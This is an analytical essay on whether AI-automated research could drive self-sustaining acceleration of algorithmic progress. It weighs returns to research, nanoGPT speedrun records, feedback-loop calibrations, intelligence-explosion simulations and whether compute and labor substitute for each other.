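The estimates also disagree because some improvements, like the mixture-of-experts design in Davidson's example, help large training runs far more than small ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose experiments Epoch AI describes, compared a modern transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in a tiny run of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much compute.

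If this trend continues up to 10²³ operations, the total gain from the LSTM to the modern transformer is more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from two changes, the switch to transformers and the discovery that developers should train smaller models on more text. The other improvements Gundlach and colleagues tested added little.

Even if researchers had discovered nothing after the transformer, growing training runs would have produced gains that looked like a steady stream of discoveries. With a fixed amount of compute, those gains would have stopped. If much of the past progress came from growing training runs in this way, estimates of *r* based on it are too high for a feedback loop that has to run on existing chips.

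However, the 20,000-fold figure is uncertain because it extrapolates the trend five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments, which used 10¹⁸ operations. The study also leaves out improvements in data and post-training.

Ho thinks better data may explain even more. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10-fold progress each year would make the newer model about a million times as efficient. Their designs don't seem different enough to explain that gain. But developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text and text written by other models, and they spend billions of dollars on data. In *distillation*, a small model learns from the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute.

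Distillation contributes more to measured progress than to a feedback loop. It lets developers reach an existing level of performance with much less compute, but somebody has to train the larger model first. Other data improvements could contribute to the loop directly, since AI systems can filter text and write exercises for training later models. But if the useful data has to come from paid experts, faster AI research won't produce it any sooner.

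### The nanoGPT speed records

Public competitions avoid some of these problems, because everyone works toward the same target and publishes the code. In the *nanoGPT speedrun*, contributors compete to train a small language model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 on a collection of web text in the shortest time, using eight H100 chips. Under the rules in Jordan (2024), *Modded-NanoGPT*, they may change almost anything except the text, and they have to repeat the run enough times to rule out luck.

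| Period | Record at start | Record at end | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 minutes | 3 minutes | 15× |
| February to early July 2025 | 180 seconds | 178 seconds | 1.01× |
| July 2025 to March 2026 | 178 seconds | 86 seconds | 2.1× |
| March to May 2026 | 86 seconds | 81 seconds | 1.06× |
| May to October 2026 | 81 seconds | 40 seconds | 2× |
| 28 October 2026 | 40 seconds | 6.7 seconds | 6× |

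Until the last row, this looks a lot like diminishing returns. The median record in 2024 cut the time by 10%. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the later records, and the first 25 after the stall began in February 2025 had a median cut of 1.1%. Records came more often, at about four a month between February 2025 and March 2026, compared with a little over two a month in 2024. But the faster pace was nowhere near enough to make up for the smaller cuts.

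Each small gain could also take a lot of work. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students tried dozens of ideas to take 0.6 seconds off the record. About a third of the ideas failed at the first test. Most attempts to replace part of the existing code made it worse, because other people had already spent months tuning that part. The change that finally worked added a small correction to the attention layers and left everything else in place.

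However, the early pace came partly from catching up with known techniques. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, classified the first 77 records by where the idea came from. Techniques taken directly from existing papers and software sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted techniques by a further factor of 3, and ideas invented for the speedrun by a further factor of 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records relied on an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. So the slowdown after 2024 came partly from running out of known techniques to copy, while the rate of invention went up.

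Brunborg then achieved the sixfold improvement by giving the model hints from *n-grams*, short sequences of tokens that it can look up instead of learning. This one change was a larger gain than all the records since the start of 2025 combined, which had made training 5.4 times as fast. The long series of shrinking gains before it had shown that one approach was close to exhausted, but had not ruled out a better one.

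It is less clear how much such a discovery would help a frontier developer. Looking up common phrases probably helps a small, briefly trained model much more than a large one that already knows them. Jordan concedes that some of the speedrun's techniques are unlikely to work at larger scales. But Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters that first appeared in the third record, was used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. In October 2024, Jordan used the speedrun code to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which matched GPT-2 for $233 instead of $576.

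Hardware limits have played little part so far. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that nearly all of the speedup through early 2026 came from using fewer operations, and that running them faster contributed only a factor of about 1.1. A competition limited to kernels would have run out of room for improvement much sooner.

### What AI systems have found

Four of the first 77 records each credit an AI system alongside a person. The first, from the company Hiverge, cut the time by 1.2%, about as much as a typical human record of that period. METR rates all four ideas as shallow or moderate, but it rates most recent human records the same way. One of the systems, Station, found that a setting had had no effect in the compiled code for months, which the human contributors had missed. Nobody has published how many failed attempts or how much compute these records took, so we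 can't tell whether AI found them more efficiently than people would have.

In June 2026, the company Recursive reported a stronger result, the best to date on three tests, including training speed for small models. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment and uses the result to choose what to try next. This makes it harder to argue that AI can only copy what people have already done in the competition, though we can't tell much from a record about how much human guidance or compute went into it.

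The effort involved is easier to see in a separate version of the speedrun. Contributors may change only the optimizer (the method that adjusts the parameters) and a few related settings, and try to reach the target in as few training steps as possible. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents did about 10,000 runs over two weeks, using about 14,000 chip-hours. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990.

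Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* later compared 18 models on the same task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, closing 82% of the gap between the starting code and the human record, which had improved in the meantime. The published scores imply that the starting code took about 3,290 steps and the human record about 2,600.

Fable 5 cut 280 steps in its first 24 hours, reaching 3,010, then took almost eight more days to cut another 284. From the end of the first day to the end of the search, its cumulative effort doubled about three times while the number of steps fell by only 9%, which implies an *r* of about 0.05. Improvements clearly got harder to find within this single search, and far faster than they would with an *r* near 1.

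This figure is too low to apply to AI research as a whole. It leaves out the years of human work that went into the starting code. Counting that work would make the agent's extra week a much smaller increase in total effort. The rules also limited the agent to one part of the training method, so it could not work on another when that part stopped yielding gains.

OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 saved only 56 steps in its first 24 hours, a fifth of what Fable 5 saved. To keep progress from slowing, a newer model has to outpace the rising difficulty by roughly that margin, and its gain in research ability has to come from AI-discovered improvements. But Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 may come as much from more compute or better data as from AI discoveries.

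## How strong must the feedback be?

Cunningham and colleagues derive a testable condition for AI's growing help with research to outpace the rising difficulty of finding improvements. They estimate that one extra point on a standard index of AI capability would have to make research about 15% more productive, and that each point has made it about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared in early 2025. The feedback therefore seems too weak at present, but it is probably getting stronger, and other reasonable assumptions would already put it above the threshold.

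### Multiplying along a loop

In the model, higher algorithmic efficiency lets a developer train a more capable AI system with the same compute. A more capable system gets more research done, which raises efficiency again. Human labor and compute stay fixed, so any acceleration has to come from this loop.

Each link in the loop has an *elasticity*, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 2%, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.2%. The loop's strength is then 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so a 1% gain in efficiency speeds up discovery by 0.4%.

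Efficiency also affects discovery directly, because researchers build on earlier ideas but also use up the easy ones. The strength of this separate loop adds to that of the first, so if the direct effect is 0.5, the total is 0.9.

"Discovery" here means the absolute amount of efficiency that researchers add each month. When efficiency is 1% higher, they have to add 1% more per month just to keep the same percentage growth. The outcome therefore depends on how the total compares with 1:

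| Total strength | Growth with labor and compute fixed |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Efficiency keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year |
| Exactly 1 | Efficiency rises by the same percentage each year |
| Above 1 | The percentage rises, which is self-sustaining acceleration |

In the example, raising the 0.2 to 0.3 increases the total from 0.9 to 1.1, so a modest change in one link can switch the system from slowing down to speeding up.

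Progress could have been steady for years even with a total below 1, because developers have kept adding staff and chips. In that case, progress would slow if they stopped adding them.

### Where the 15% comes from

To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as

returns to research × research gain per point of capability × points per unit of efficiency > 1

The calculation sets the returns to research, *r*, at 1 and measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Across past models, the index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). A doubling of compute is worth about 4.5 points, and a tenfold increase about 15. The calculation also assumes that a gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability as much as an equal increase in compute.

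With these values, the loop accelerates if each point makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by at least about 15%.

### What the 9% rests on

Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear productivity gain from AI. In a later survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's abilities and risks), Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4).

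The fourfold gain is the weakest part of this calculation. It is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely an overestimate. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. At those gains, each point would be worth only 2–4%. Research also needs compute for experiments, so finishing tasks faster doesn't speed it up by the same factor. The survey behind the fourfold figure accompanied Mythos Preview, but the 16-point lead is from a different model.

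But an average over 16 points can hide a steep rise. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, those points would have met the threshold.

The result depends just as much on *r*. In the table, research effort always grows threefold a year, while the growth of algorithmic efficiency varies across Anson Ho's range of 2-fold to 50-fold.

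| Yearly growth in efficiency | *r* | Research gain needed per point | Loop strength at 9% per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 | 24% | 0.4 |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |
| 50-fold | 3.6 | 4% | 2.1 |

Ho's best guess is 10-fold growth, at which 9% per point would already be enough. But if AI coding has made research effort grow faster than threefold a year, *r* is lower again.

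Spending data offer another way to estimate the value of a point. If developers divide their budgets sensibly, a point is worth

(gain in AI labor per point) × (share of R&D spending that goes to running AI for research)

Cunningham and colleagues derive the first factor from a 2023 study of the tradeoff between training and inference, which implies that one more point is as useful as running 15–30% more copies of the same AI. To reach the 15% threshold, developers would then have to spend at least half of their R&D budget on running AI. In one July week, Anthropic used 12% of its R&D compute for AI-driven research. At that share, a point would be worth 2–4%, about the same as METR's survey suggests, and probably less once salaries and data count toward the budget. But the study is old, and the share is changing fast.

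In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say the most uncertain link is the effect of capability on algorithmic progress, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### A 1% saving, once round the loop

Suppose an AI system finds code that makes training 1% more efficient. The table shows the effect of that gain at each step of the loop, using the calibration above. It is illustrative because nobody has measured these steps for a real gain.

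| Step | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training gets cheaper | The saving applies to all training, and the developer puts all of it into a better model | Efficiency up 1% |
| The next model improves | Efficiency counts as much as compute, at 6.5 points per 2.7-fold increase | Capability up 0.065 points |
| Research speeds up | Researchers switch to the new model, and each point is worth 9% | Research productivity up 0.59% |
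| Researchers find more | *r* is 1, labor and compute stay fixed, and the extra research has had its full effect | Efficiency up another 0.59% |

The saving produces a further saving 59% as large, so *q* is about 0.59. The next pass adds 0.34%, the one after that 0.2%, and the total approaches 2.4%. If a point is worth only 2–4%, *q* falls to 0.13–0.26 and the total to 1.15–1.35%.

The effect of one such pass would be too small to detect. It takes about fifteen savings of 1% to gain one point of capability, which is the difference between two successive versions of Opus. The 0.59% returned by the pass equals less than two days of growth in computing capacity at 3.3-fold a year.

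Even the 2.4% holds only if the first saving adds to what researchers would have found anyway. If they would have found the same code a few months later, the developer is only ahead of schedule. Its lead then shrinks, because it has one fewer easy improvement left to make. In this model, feedback with a *q* of 0.59 makes the lead last about 2.4 times as long, but can't stop it from shrinking.

### When AI speeds up only one part

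AI will probably improve some parts of model development much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues show what this does to the loop with a model of two necessary processes whose compute costs add up. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are their efficiencies, overall efficiency *A* follows from

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

If AI improves only the second process, Amdahl's law implies that each gain there matters less than the last, which can make the acceleration temporary.

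The table's example starts with both processes requiring the same resources. It assumes very strong feedback, in which each 1% gain in overall efficiency speeds up discovery in the second process by 4%.

| Efficiency of the second process | Its share of the cost | Overall efficiency | Growth rate of overall efficiency (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 50% | 1× | 100 |
| 1.5× | 40% | 1.2× | 111 |
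| 2× | 33% | 1.33× | 105 |
| 4× | 20% | 1.6× | 66 |
| 8× | 11% | 1.78× | 28 |
| 16× | 6% | 1.88× | 9 |

Growth speeds up by 11%, then drops back to its starting rate soon after the second process has doubled in efficiency. By the last row, growth has nearly stopped. Overall efficiency can never double, because the first process still uses as many resources as before.

When the second process is eight times as efficient as it was at the start, its own growth rate is still 25% above the starting level, but overall growth has fallen by almost three-quarters. Measurements of a single process, such as how quickly AI improves kernels, can therefore look like acceleration while the system as a whole slows down.

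The spurt continues if AI also learns to speed up the first process. This is less likely if testing ideas for it takes a lot of resources. A low ceiling on the second process, such as the hardware limit on kernels, would end the spurt even sooner.

### The loop through revenue

This section has so far treated compute as fixed. But better models also bring in revenue and investment, which developers use to buy more chips, and those chips train better models and run more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues include these economic loops using a method for several inputs that grow together, from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek. Here too, the strengths of the loops add up, and the total has to exceed 1.

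The core loop's 0.59 is 0.41 short of 1. If compute purchases rise in proportion to a developer's budget, training compute alone would close that gap once each point of capability increased the budget by about 6%. That is a 2.7-fold increase over the 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's compute spending has grown by more than that in a single year.

We can't safely conclude that the total already exceeds 1. Much of the money comes from investors betting on later models, so we can't credit the whole increase to the capability of current ones. Spending could also stop growing well before the models stop improving.

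One company can sustain the economic loop more easily than the whole industry can, because it can outbid others for existing chips, while the industry needs new factories and power plants. The loop still looks weak for the world economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years.

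The core loop needs AI that is good at AI research, while the economic loop needs AI that customers will pay for. If AI became much better at optimizing code but hardly better at other work, research could accelerate without much extra revenue to buy chips. If AI instead improved mostly at other work, the extra revenue could buy chips that speed up research, but an acceleration that depends on buying more chips would not count as self-sustaining.

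### Fast progress and self-amplification

Burtsev's reproduction number, which also has its threshold at 1, comes from the study of systems with delayed feedback:

*R* = *χa*/*σ*

Here *a* is how much an improvement in AI could raise later research productivity, and *χ* (chi) is the fraction of that potential that remains after testing, training and deployment. For example, a kernel that is fast only in isolation contributes nothing to later productivity. The hardening rate, *σ* (sigma), is how quickly further progress gets harder. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues corresponds to an *R* of about 0.6.

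Doubling a developer's research capacity leaves *R* unchanged, because the developer finds improvements twice as fast but also uses up the easy ones twice as fast. A large company with an *R* of 0.6 could therefore outpace a small one with an *R* of 1.1 for years, even though only the small company's gains amplify themselves. Extra compute changes *R* only if it changes the feedback loop, for example by letting the company test a larger fraction of its AI's ideas.

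Burtsev also simulated AI progress toward a fixed limit, with artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 50% of that limit and superintelligence at 80%. As AI improves, more of its research reaches the next model, but progress also gets harder, so *R* rises to a peak and then falls.

| Highest value of *R* | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24 | 72 |
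| 0.2 | 21 | 53 |
| 1.1 | 13 | 12 |
| 2.1 | 8 | 3 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Burtsev took the 24 years from surveys of experts and chose the strength of the feedback to produce contrasting cases, so these are not forecasts. But they show that feedback far below 1 can still save decades if progress would otherwise be slow. They also show that nothing dramatic happens at 1 itself. In the third row, *R* exceeds 1 only slightly and falls back below it well before AGI.

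Several developers can cross the threshold together even when none does so alone. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads to further improvements 0.6 times as large at that company and 0.5 times as large at the other. Their combined reproduction number is 1.1. Published techniques like FlashAttention spread between companies like this, so a company that measures only the feedback from its own research may underestimate the feedback across the field.

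### How short can a cycle get?

The loop condition determines whether gains grow, but the *cycle time*, the delay before a discovery helps to produce the next one, limits how fast they can grow. In Burtsev's model, even unlimited research capacity can't push the growth rate of an amplifying gain above

ln(*R*) / cycle time

With an *R* of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, a gain takes at least 1.9 years to double. With a one-month cycle, it can double in under four months. Shorter cycles would make gains grow much faster once *R* exceeded 1, but would not by themselves raise *R* above 1.

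Ord uses cycle time to challenge the most extreme predictions. In the standard equations, any growth that keeps accelerating reaches infinity by a fixed date. For example, if *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling takes 100 days, infinitely many doublings fit into about two and a half years.

Few people expect growth to literally become infinite by a fixed date, since some limit would intervene. Ord argues that the equations allow it because they treat feedback as continuous. Real AI systems improve in steps, so the time each step takes would have to shrink toward zero.

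The cycles also have to shorten fast enough. If each cycle takes half as long as the one before (6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on), infinitely many fit into a year, and capability would reach infinity even if each cycle added only the same fixed amount. If the cycles last 6, 3, 2 and 1.5 months and so on (6 divided by the number of the cycle), their total length has no limit, so capability would never reach infinity, no matter how much each cycle added.

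Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycles can become arbitrarily short. An AI agent can rewrite its own *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making method could take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so he expects them to stop producing gains soon unless the slower loops also advance.

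He finds it more plausible that growth speeds up while AI shortens the cycle from human to machine speed, then settles at a faster but steady percentage rate, and finally levels off. This could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace never increased again, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

Ord shows that growth over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how the feedback behaves later. A measured loop strength of 1.2 today would be evidence of acceleration now, but it could fall back below 1 within the next few cycles. Cunningham and colleagues likewise apply their condition only to the present.

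### Large accelerations that end

A temporary acceleration could still be enormous. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulations start when AI has fully automated AI research, with 30 AI systems replacing each human researcher and each system thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays fixed from then on. People still do much of the research today, so the current strength of the feedback loop is not direct evidence against their results.

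Davidson and Houlden drew the inputs for each simulation at random from ranges they considered plausible:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speedup of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to research (*r*) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |

In each simulation, *r* falls steadily as the software improves, and reaches zero at the limit. With the median values, it drops below 1 after software has improved by about two of the 11 possible factors of ten. Progress accelerates until then and slows down afterwards, but remains fast for a while.

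In about 60% of the simulations, AI made at least three years of progress within one year, and in about 20% it made at least ten. A "year of progress" means the progress made in a year at the recent pace, including gains from new chips. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of that progress, so with compute fixed, making three years of progress in one requires software to improve six times as fast as it has recently.

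The immediate speedup seems to affect these results more than the feedback that follows. About 60% of the speedups in the assumed range are at least sixfold, and 17% are at least twentyfold, the rate needed for ten years of progress in one year. These shares nearly match the simulated probabilities, apparently because the simulations that accelerate after the start roughly offset those that slow down.

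The evidence for the immediate speedup is thin. It includes a survey of five AI researchers, who estimated a 2-fold to 20-fold speedup in overall AI progress, and a simple economic model that gives a 15-fold speedup for software. Both depend on how much a lab can achieve with 900 times as much research labor but no additional chips for experiments. Earlier AI systems may also have made many of the easy improvements before full automation arrives, which would make this speedup smaller.

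Davidson and Houlden also ran a version in which developers must retrain their models as progress speeds up. Each time the pace doubles, the AI has to use some of its software gains to halve training time instead of improving the model. This requirement barely changed the probabilities, partly because slower progress leaves more time for training. But the version lets training time keep shrinking, while Ord expects cycle times to hit a minimum. If that minimum were several months, developers could train only a few new models in a year, so each would have to be a very large improvement on the last to fit ten years of progress into one.

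## Does cheaper inference mean more AI researchers?

If inference takes 20% less compute, a developer can run 1.25 times as many AI research agents on the same chips as soon as the faster code is deployed. But research won't speed up by as much, because some of the extra agents will duplicate each other's work and all of them need chips to test their ideas. It is unclear whether more labor can make up for a shortage of compute for experiments, and the main attempt to measure this produced two opposite results.

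### More agents from the same chips

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, calculate the size of an AI workforce as

number of agents = algorithmic efficiency × inference compute / compute per agent

Suppose a developer sets aside 10,000 chips for research agents and each agent uses half a chip. The developer can run 20,000 agents. If better code raises efficiency by 25%, each agent uses 20% less of a chip, and the developer can run 25,000.

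A training speedup takes months to have a similar effect because the developer first has to train and test a new model. Apart from that delay, the two savings seem to be worth about the same. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, a developer that makes training 20% cheaper and puts the savings into a better model gains about 1.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The old study they use to compare training with inference implies that running 25% more copies of the existing model is worth about 1 to 1.5 points.

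### Ways to make inference cheaper

| Method | What it saves | Does it change the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Stores and multiplies numbers with fewer bits | Yes, slightly |
| Caching | Reuses earlier results instead of recalculating them | No, if the results still apply exactly |
| Sparse attention | Skips the parts of the text that seem least relevant | Yes |
| Speculative decoding | Generates several tokens per pass through the large model | No |
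| Kernel fusion | Combines operations so that data makes fewer trips to memory | Only through rounding |

Caching matters a lot for agents, which keep adding short pieces of text to a long record of their work. If the record has 50,000 tokens and the next step adds 500, a server that has cached its earlier results needs to process only the new 500.

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Checking four tokens takes about as long as generating one, because the chip has to read the same parameters either way. If each drafted token has an 80% chance of being right, a four-token draft yields about 3.4 tokens per pass. The gain is smaller on a server that already runs many agents at once, because arithmetic is the bottleneck there. So speculative decoding often makes each agent faster without letting the server run many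 more agents.

Methods that change a model's output can cost more than they save. Suppose quantization makes each attempt at a task 20% cheaper but lowers the agent's success rate from 50% to 40%. The developer now needs an average of 2.5 attempts per success instead of 2, so each success costs the same as before. If the success rate fell below 40%, each success would cost more.

### How agents sped up a video model

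In September 2026, Li, Yu and colleagues at NVIDIA reported in *Sol-H3* a large inference speedup for MiniMax-H3, an open model with 33 billion parameters that generates video with sound. They call part of their method a "Recursive Self-Improvement loop", in which AI agents look for the slowest operations, try new kernels, memory layouts and ways of exchanging data between chips, and time the results. The agents also compare the output with that of the original code. They are not allowed to change the number of steps or the resolution, so they can't gain speed by making the task easier.

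People made those changes instead. MiniMax-H3 normally starts with random noise and turns it into a video in 49 steps. The researchers used a small add-on that lets the model finish in four. With this and the other optimizations, the model ran 12.7 to 17 times as fast on NVIDIA's GB200 chips. Eight chips generated a five-second video in 1.4 seconds instead of 18.3. Another version drafts the video at half the width and height, then uses a second model to add detail. It ran 22 to 31 times as fast as the original, depending on the hardware and the video's length.

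Li and colleagues don't report how much of this came from the agents. Cutting 49 steps to four could by itself make the model at most 12.25 times as fast. The other changes had to contribute too, because with so few steps left, fixed overhead would have taken up most of the time. For example, converting the result into a viewable video took 7.6 seconds when each of the eight chips did the whole job, and 0.4 seconds after the researchers divided and reorganized the work. Fusing the add-on's calculations into neighboring kernels, the most clearly measured change from the agents' side of the project, saved only 2.64% of the running time, with exactly the same output in the tests.

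Some of the faster methods also lowered quality in ways that a single score would miss. One version with sparse attention had the best picture quality of those compared but badly degraded dialogue. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents are well suited to problems with a clear test, but that people are still needed to design the overall process and decide which losses are acceptable.

MiniMax-H3 generates video and can't write kernels, so it did not improve itself, despite the name of the loop. Making it faster therefore did not give NVIDIA any more research agents. To get more, the agents would have to speed up the language model they run on. Kernel fusion and quantization also work for language models, but reducing the number of denoising steps doesn't help a model that writes one token at a time.

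OpenAI's agents still fail at 75% of complex inference-coding tasks, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The NVIDIA project suggests that they could do better on narrow parts of this work with automatic tests.

### From more agents to faster research

Suppose agents become 20% cheaper to run and the developer uses the entire saving to run more of them. The table shows how much faster research would progress under different assumptions. As in the Jones equation, λ measures how much extra effort helps.

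| Assumptions | Increase in the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Agents do all the research and never duplicate work (λ = 1) | 25% |
| Agents do all the research, and λ = 0.5 | 12% |
| Agents do half the research, people do the rest, and λ = 0.5 | 6% |
| Experiment compute is a strict bottleneck | 0% |

In the second row, 1.25 times as many agents get only √1.25 ≈ 1.12 times as much done. Copies of one model might duplicate each other's work even more than people do, because they tend to come up with similar ideas. A developer can reduce this by giving them different tasks or a shared record of what they have tried. The developer can also use the saving to make each agent faster instead of adding more. An agent that works 1.25 times as fast finishes the same series of tasks sooner, without adding duplicated work.

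In the last row, the extra agents have plenty of ideas but no chips to test them on. The developer would do better to keep the same number of agents and use the freed chips for experiments. If agents use 12% of R&D compute, as they did at Anthropic in one July week, cutting the compute each agent needs by 20% frees 2.4% of the total, enough for at least 2.4% more experiments.

A lab can quickly move chips from one research task to another. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted experiments with its Astra models for security reasons. Within a week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning with those models fell by 59%, but experiments with other models grew enough to offset about 85% of the drop.

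### When labor can replace compute

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that keeps its output the same raises its ratio of compute to labor by σ%. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are *substitutes*, and enough labor can make up for scarce compute. If σ is below 1, they are *complements*, and scarce compute eventually limits progress however much labor there is. A strict bottleneck is the extreme case of σ = 0, where each experiment requires a fixed amount of both and extra labor is useless without extra compute.

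Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula to combine compute *K* and labor *L* into research effort:

effort = (γ*K*^*ρ* + (1 − γ)*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ (gamma) is the weight of compute. The table shows how much effort grows if compute stays fixed, the two inputs start with equal weight, and nobody duplicates work.

| σ | Effort with 1.25× the labor | With 10× | With 100× | Limit |
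|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.12× | 4.6× | 35× | none |
| 1 | 1.12× | 3.2× | 10× | none |
| 0.7 | 1.12× | 2.4× | 3.7× | 5× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× | 1× |

With 25% more labor, the first three rows give the same result. So unless compute is very close to a strict bottleneck, σ hardly affects the value of a single 20% saving. But σ matters much more if AI multiplies research labor tenfold or a hundredfold, as it might after full automation.

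### Two estimates, two answers

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their budgets between compute and labor from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. σ is above 1 if companies responded by raising their compute per employee by a larger percentage than relative prices changed. The baseline estimate, based on 27 observations that each cover one company in one year, is 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes.

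But the baseline treats a unit of compute as equally useful whatever the size of the models. Researchers may need to test ideas at close to full size, and those tests get more expensive as models grow. The second estimate therefore replaces compute with the number of experiments near the frontier that a company can afford:

number of experiments = *x* × research compute / compute of a frontier training run

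The factor *x* reflects how well researchers can learn from small tests. If a run a thousandth of the full size is as informative as a full-size run, *x* is 1,000. Each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate of σ drops to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which labor and experiments are perfect complements.

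The margin of error is wide enough that, allowing for errors in the data, the second estimate is also compatible with a σ of about 0.7. In the table, extra labor brings no gain at the second estimate itself, but up to a fivefold gain at 0.7.

The data on research compute are a bigger problem. Whitfill and Wu took OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research to training compute, one to three, from a press report and applied it to all four companies in every year. If the ratio was wrong by a constant factor, σ would not be affected, but if the true ratio changed over time, it could be. The assumption also keeps the number of experiments near the frontier constant, so the second estimate contains no independent information about that input and mainly reflects changes in headcount. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

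The baseline has better data, but including the size of training runs in the calculation changes it more than it should, so I would put little weight on either number.

Whether compute and labor are substitutes or complements matters a lot for a feedback loop on fixed chips. If they are substitutes, Whitfill and Wu's condition for explosive growth after full automation is that the returns to research, *r*, exceed 1. If they are complements, explosive growth requires each improvement to make the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then have set off the explosion without AI.

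### Getting more from each experiment

One reply to the bottleneck argument is that more labor can make experiments smaller. Better statistical methods could let researchers predict the result of a large run from a smaller one, which raises *x*. But a small test can badly understate the value of methods that work much better at scale, like the mixture-of-experts design in Davidson's example.

Researchers can also choose experiments better. If one experiment in ten leads to an improvement, and more careful planning raises this to one in eight, researchers get 25% more improvements from the same chips. AI agents could help by reviewing code before a run starts or stopping a failed run early. They are already fairly good at monitoring. Udinmwen reports a 79% success rate on checks of training runs at OpenAI. But they seem to do little of the planning. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning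 was a minimal fraction of the text the agents produced.

Davidson raises a different objection, that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments as well as for agents. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many agents and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so neither input limits the other. Progress could then accelerate even if labor and compute were perfect complements. This works only if developers stop making their test models more capable for a while, because otherwise larger experiments would use up the gain.

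That objection applies better to general algorithmic progress than to inference savings. A kernel that only speeds up text generation doesn't make pretraining experiments cheaper, but it does help with reinforcement learning experiments, which rely heavily on inference.

Davidson also points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer experiments near the frontier than it could ten years ago. If near-frontier experiments were a strict bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it apparently didn't. However, the number of such experiments each leading company can run may have changed much less. A company that spends half as much on experiments as on its full training run can run 500 experiments at a thousandth of that run's size, whether the full run costs $1 million or $100 million.

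A thought experiment also makes a strict compute bottleneck look doubtful. If everyone at OpenAI worked ten times more slowly and its best researcher were only as good as its median one is now, progress would almost certainly slow a lot. It would be a strange coincidence if labor mattered that much up to the current level and not at all beyond it. But the benefit of additional labor could still shrink quickly. Researchers already ask for more compute, which they would not do if labor were the only thing holding them back.

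### Did AI or extra chips speed up Anthropic?

In a November 2026 report on Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

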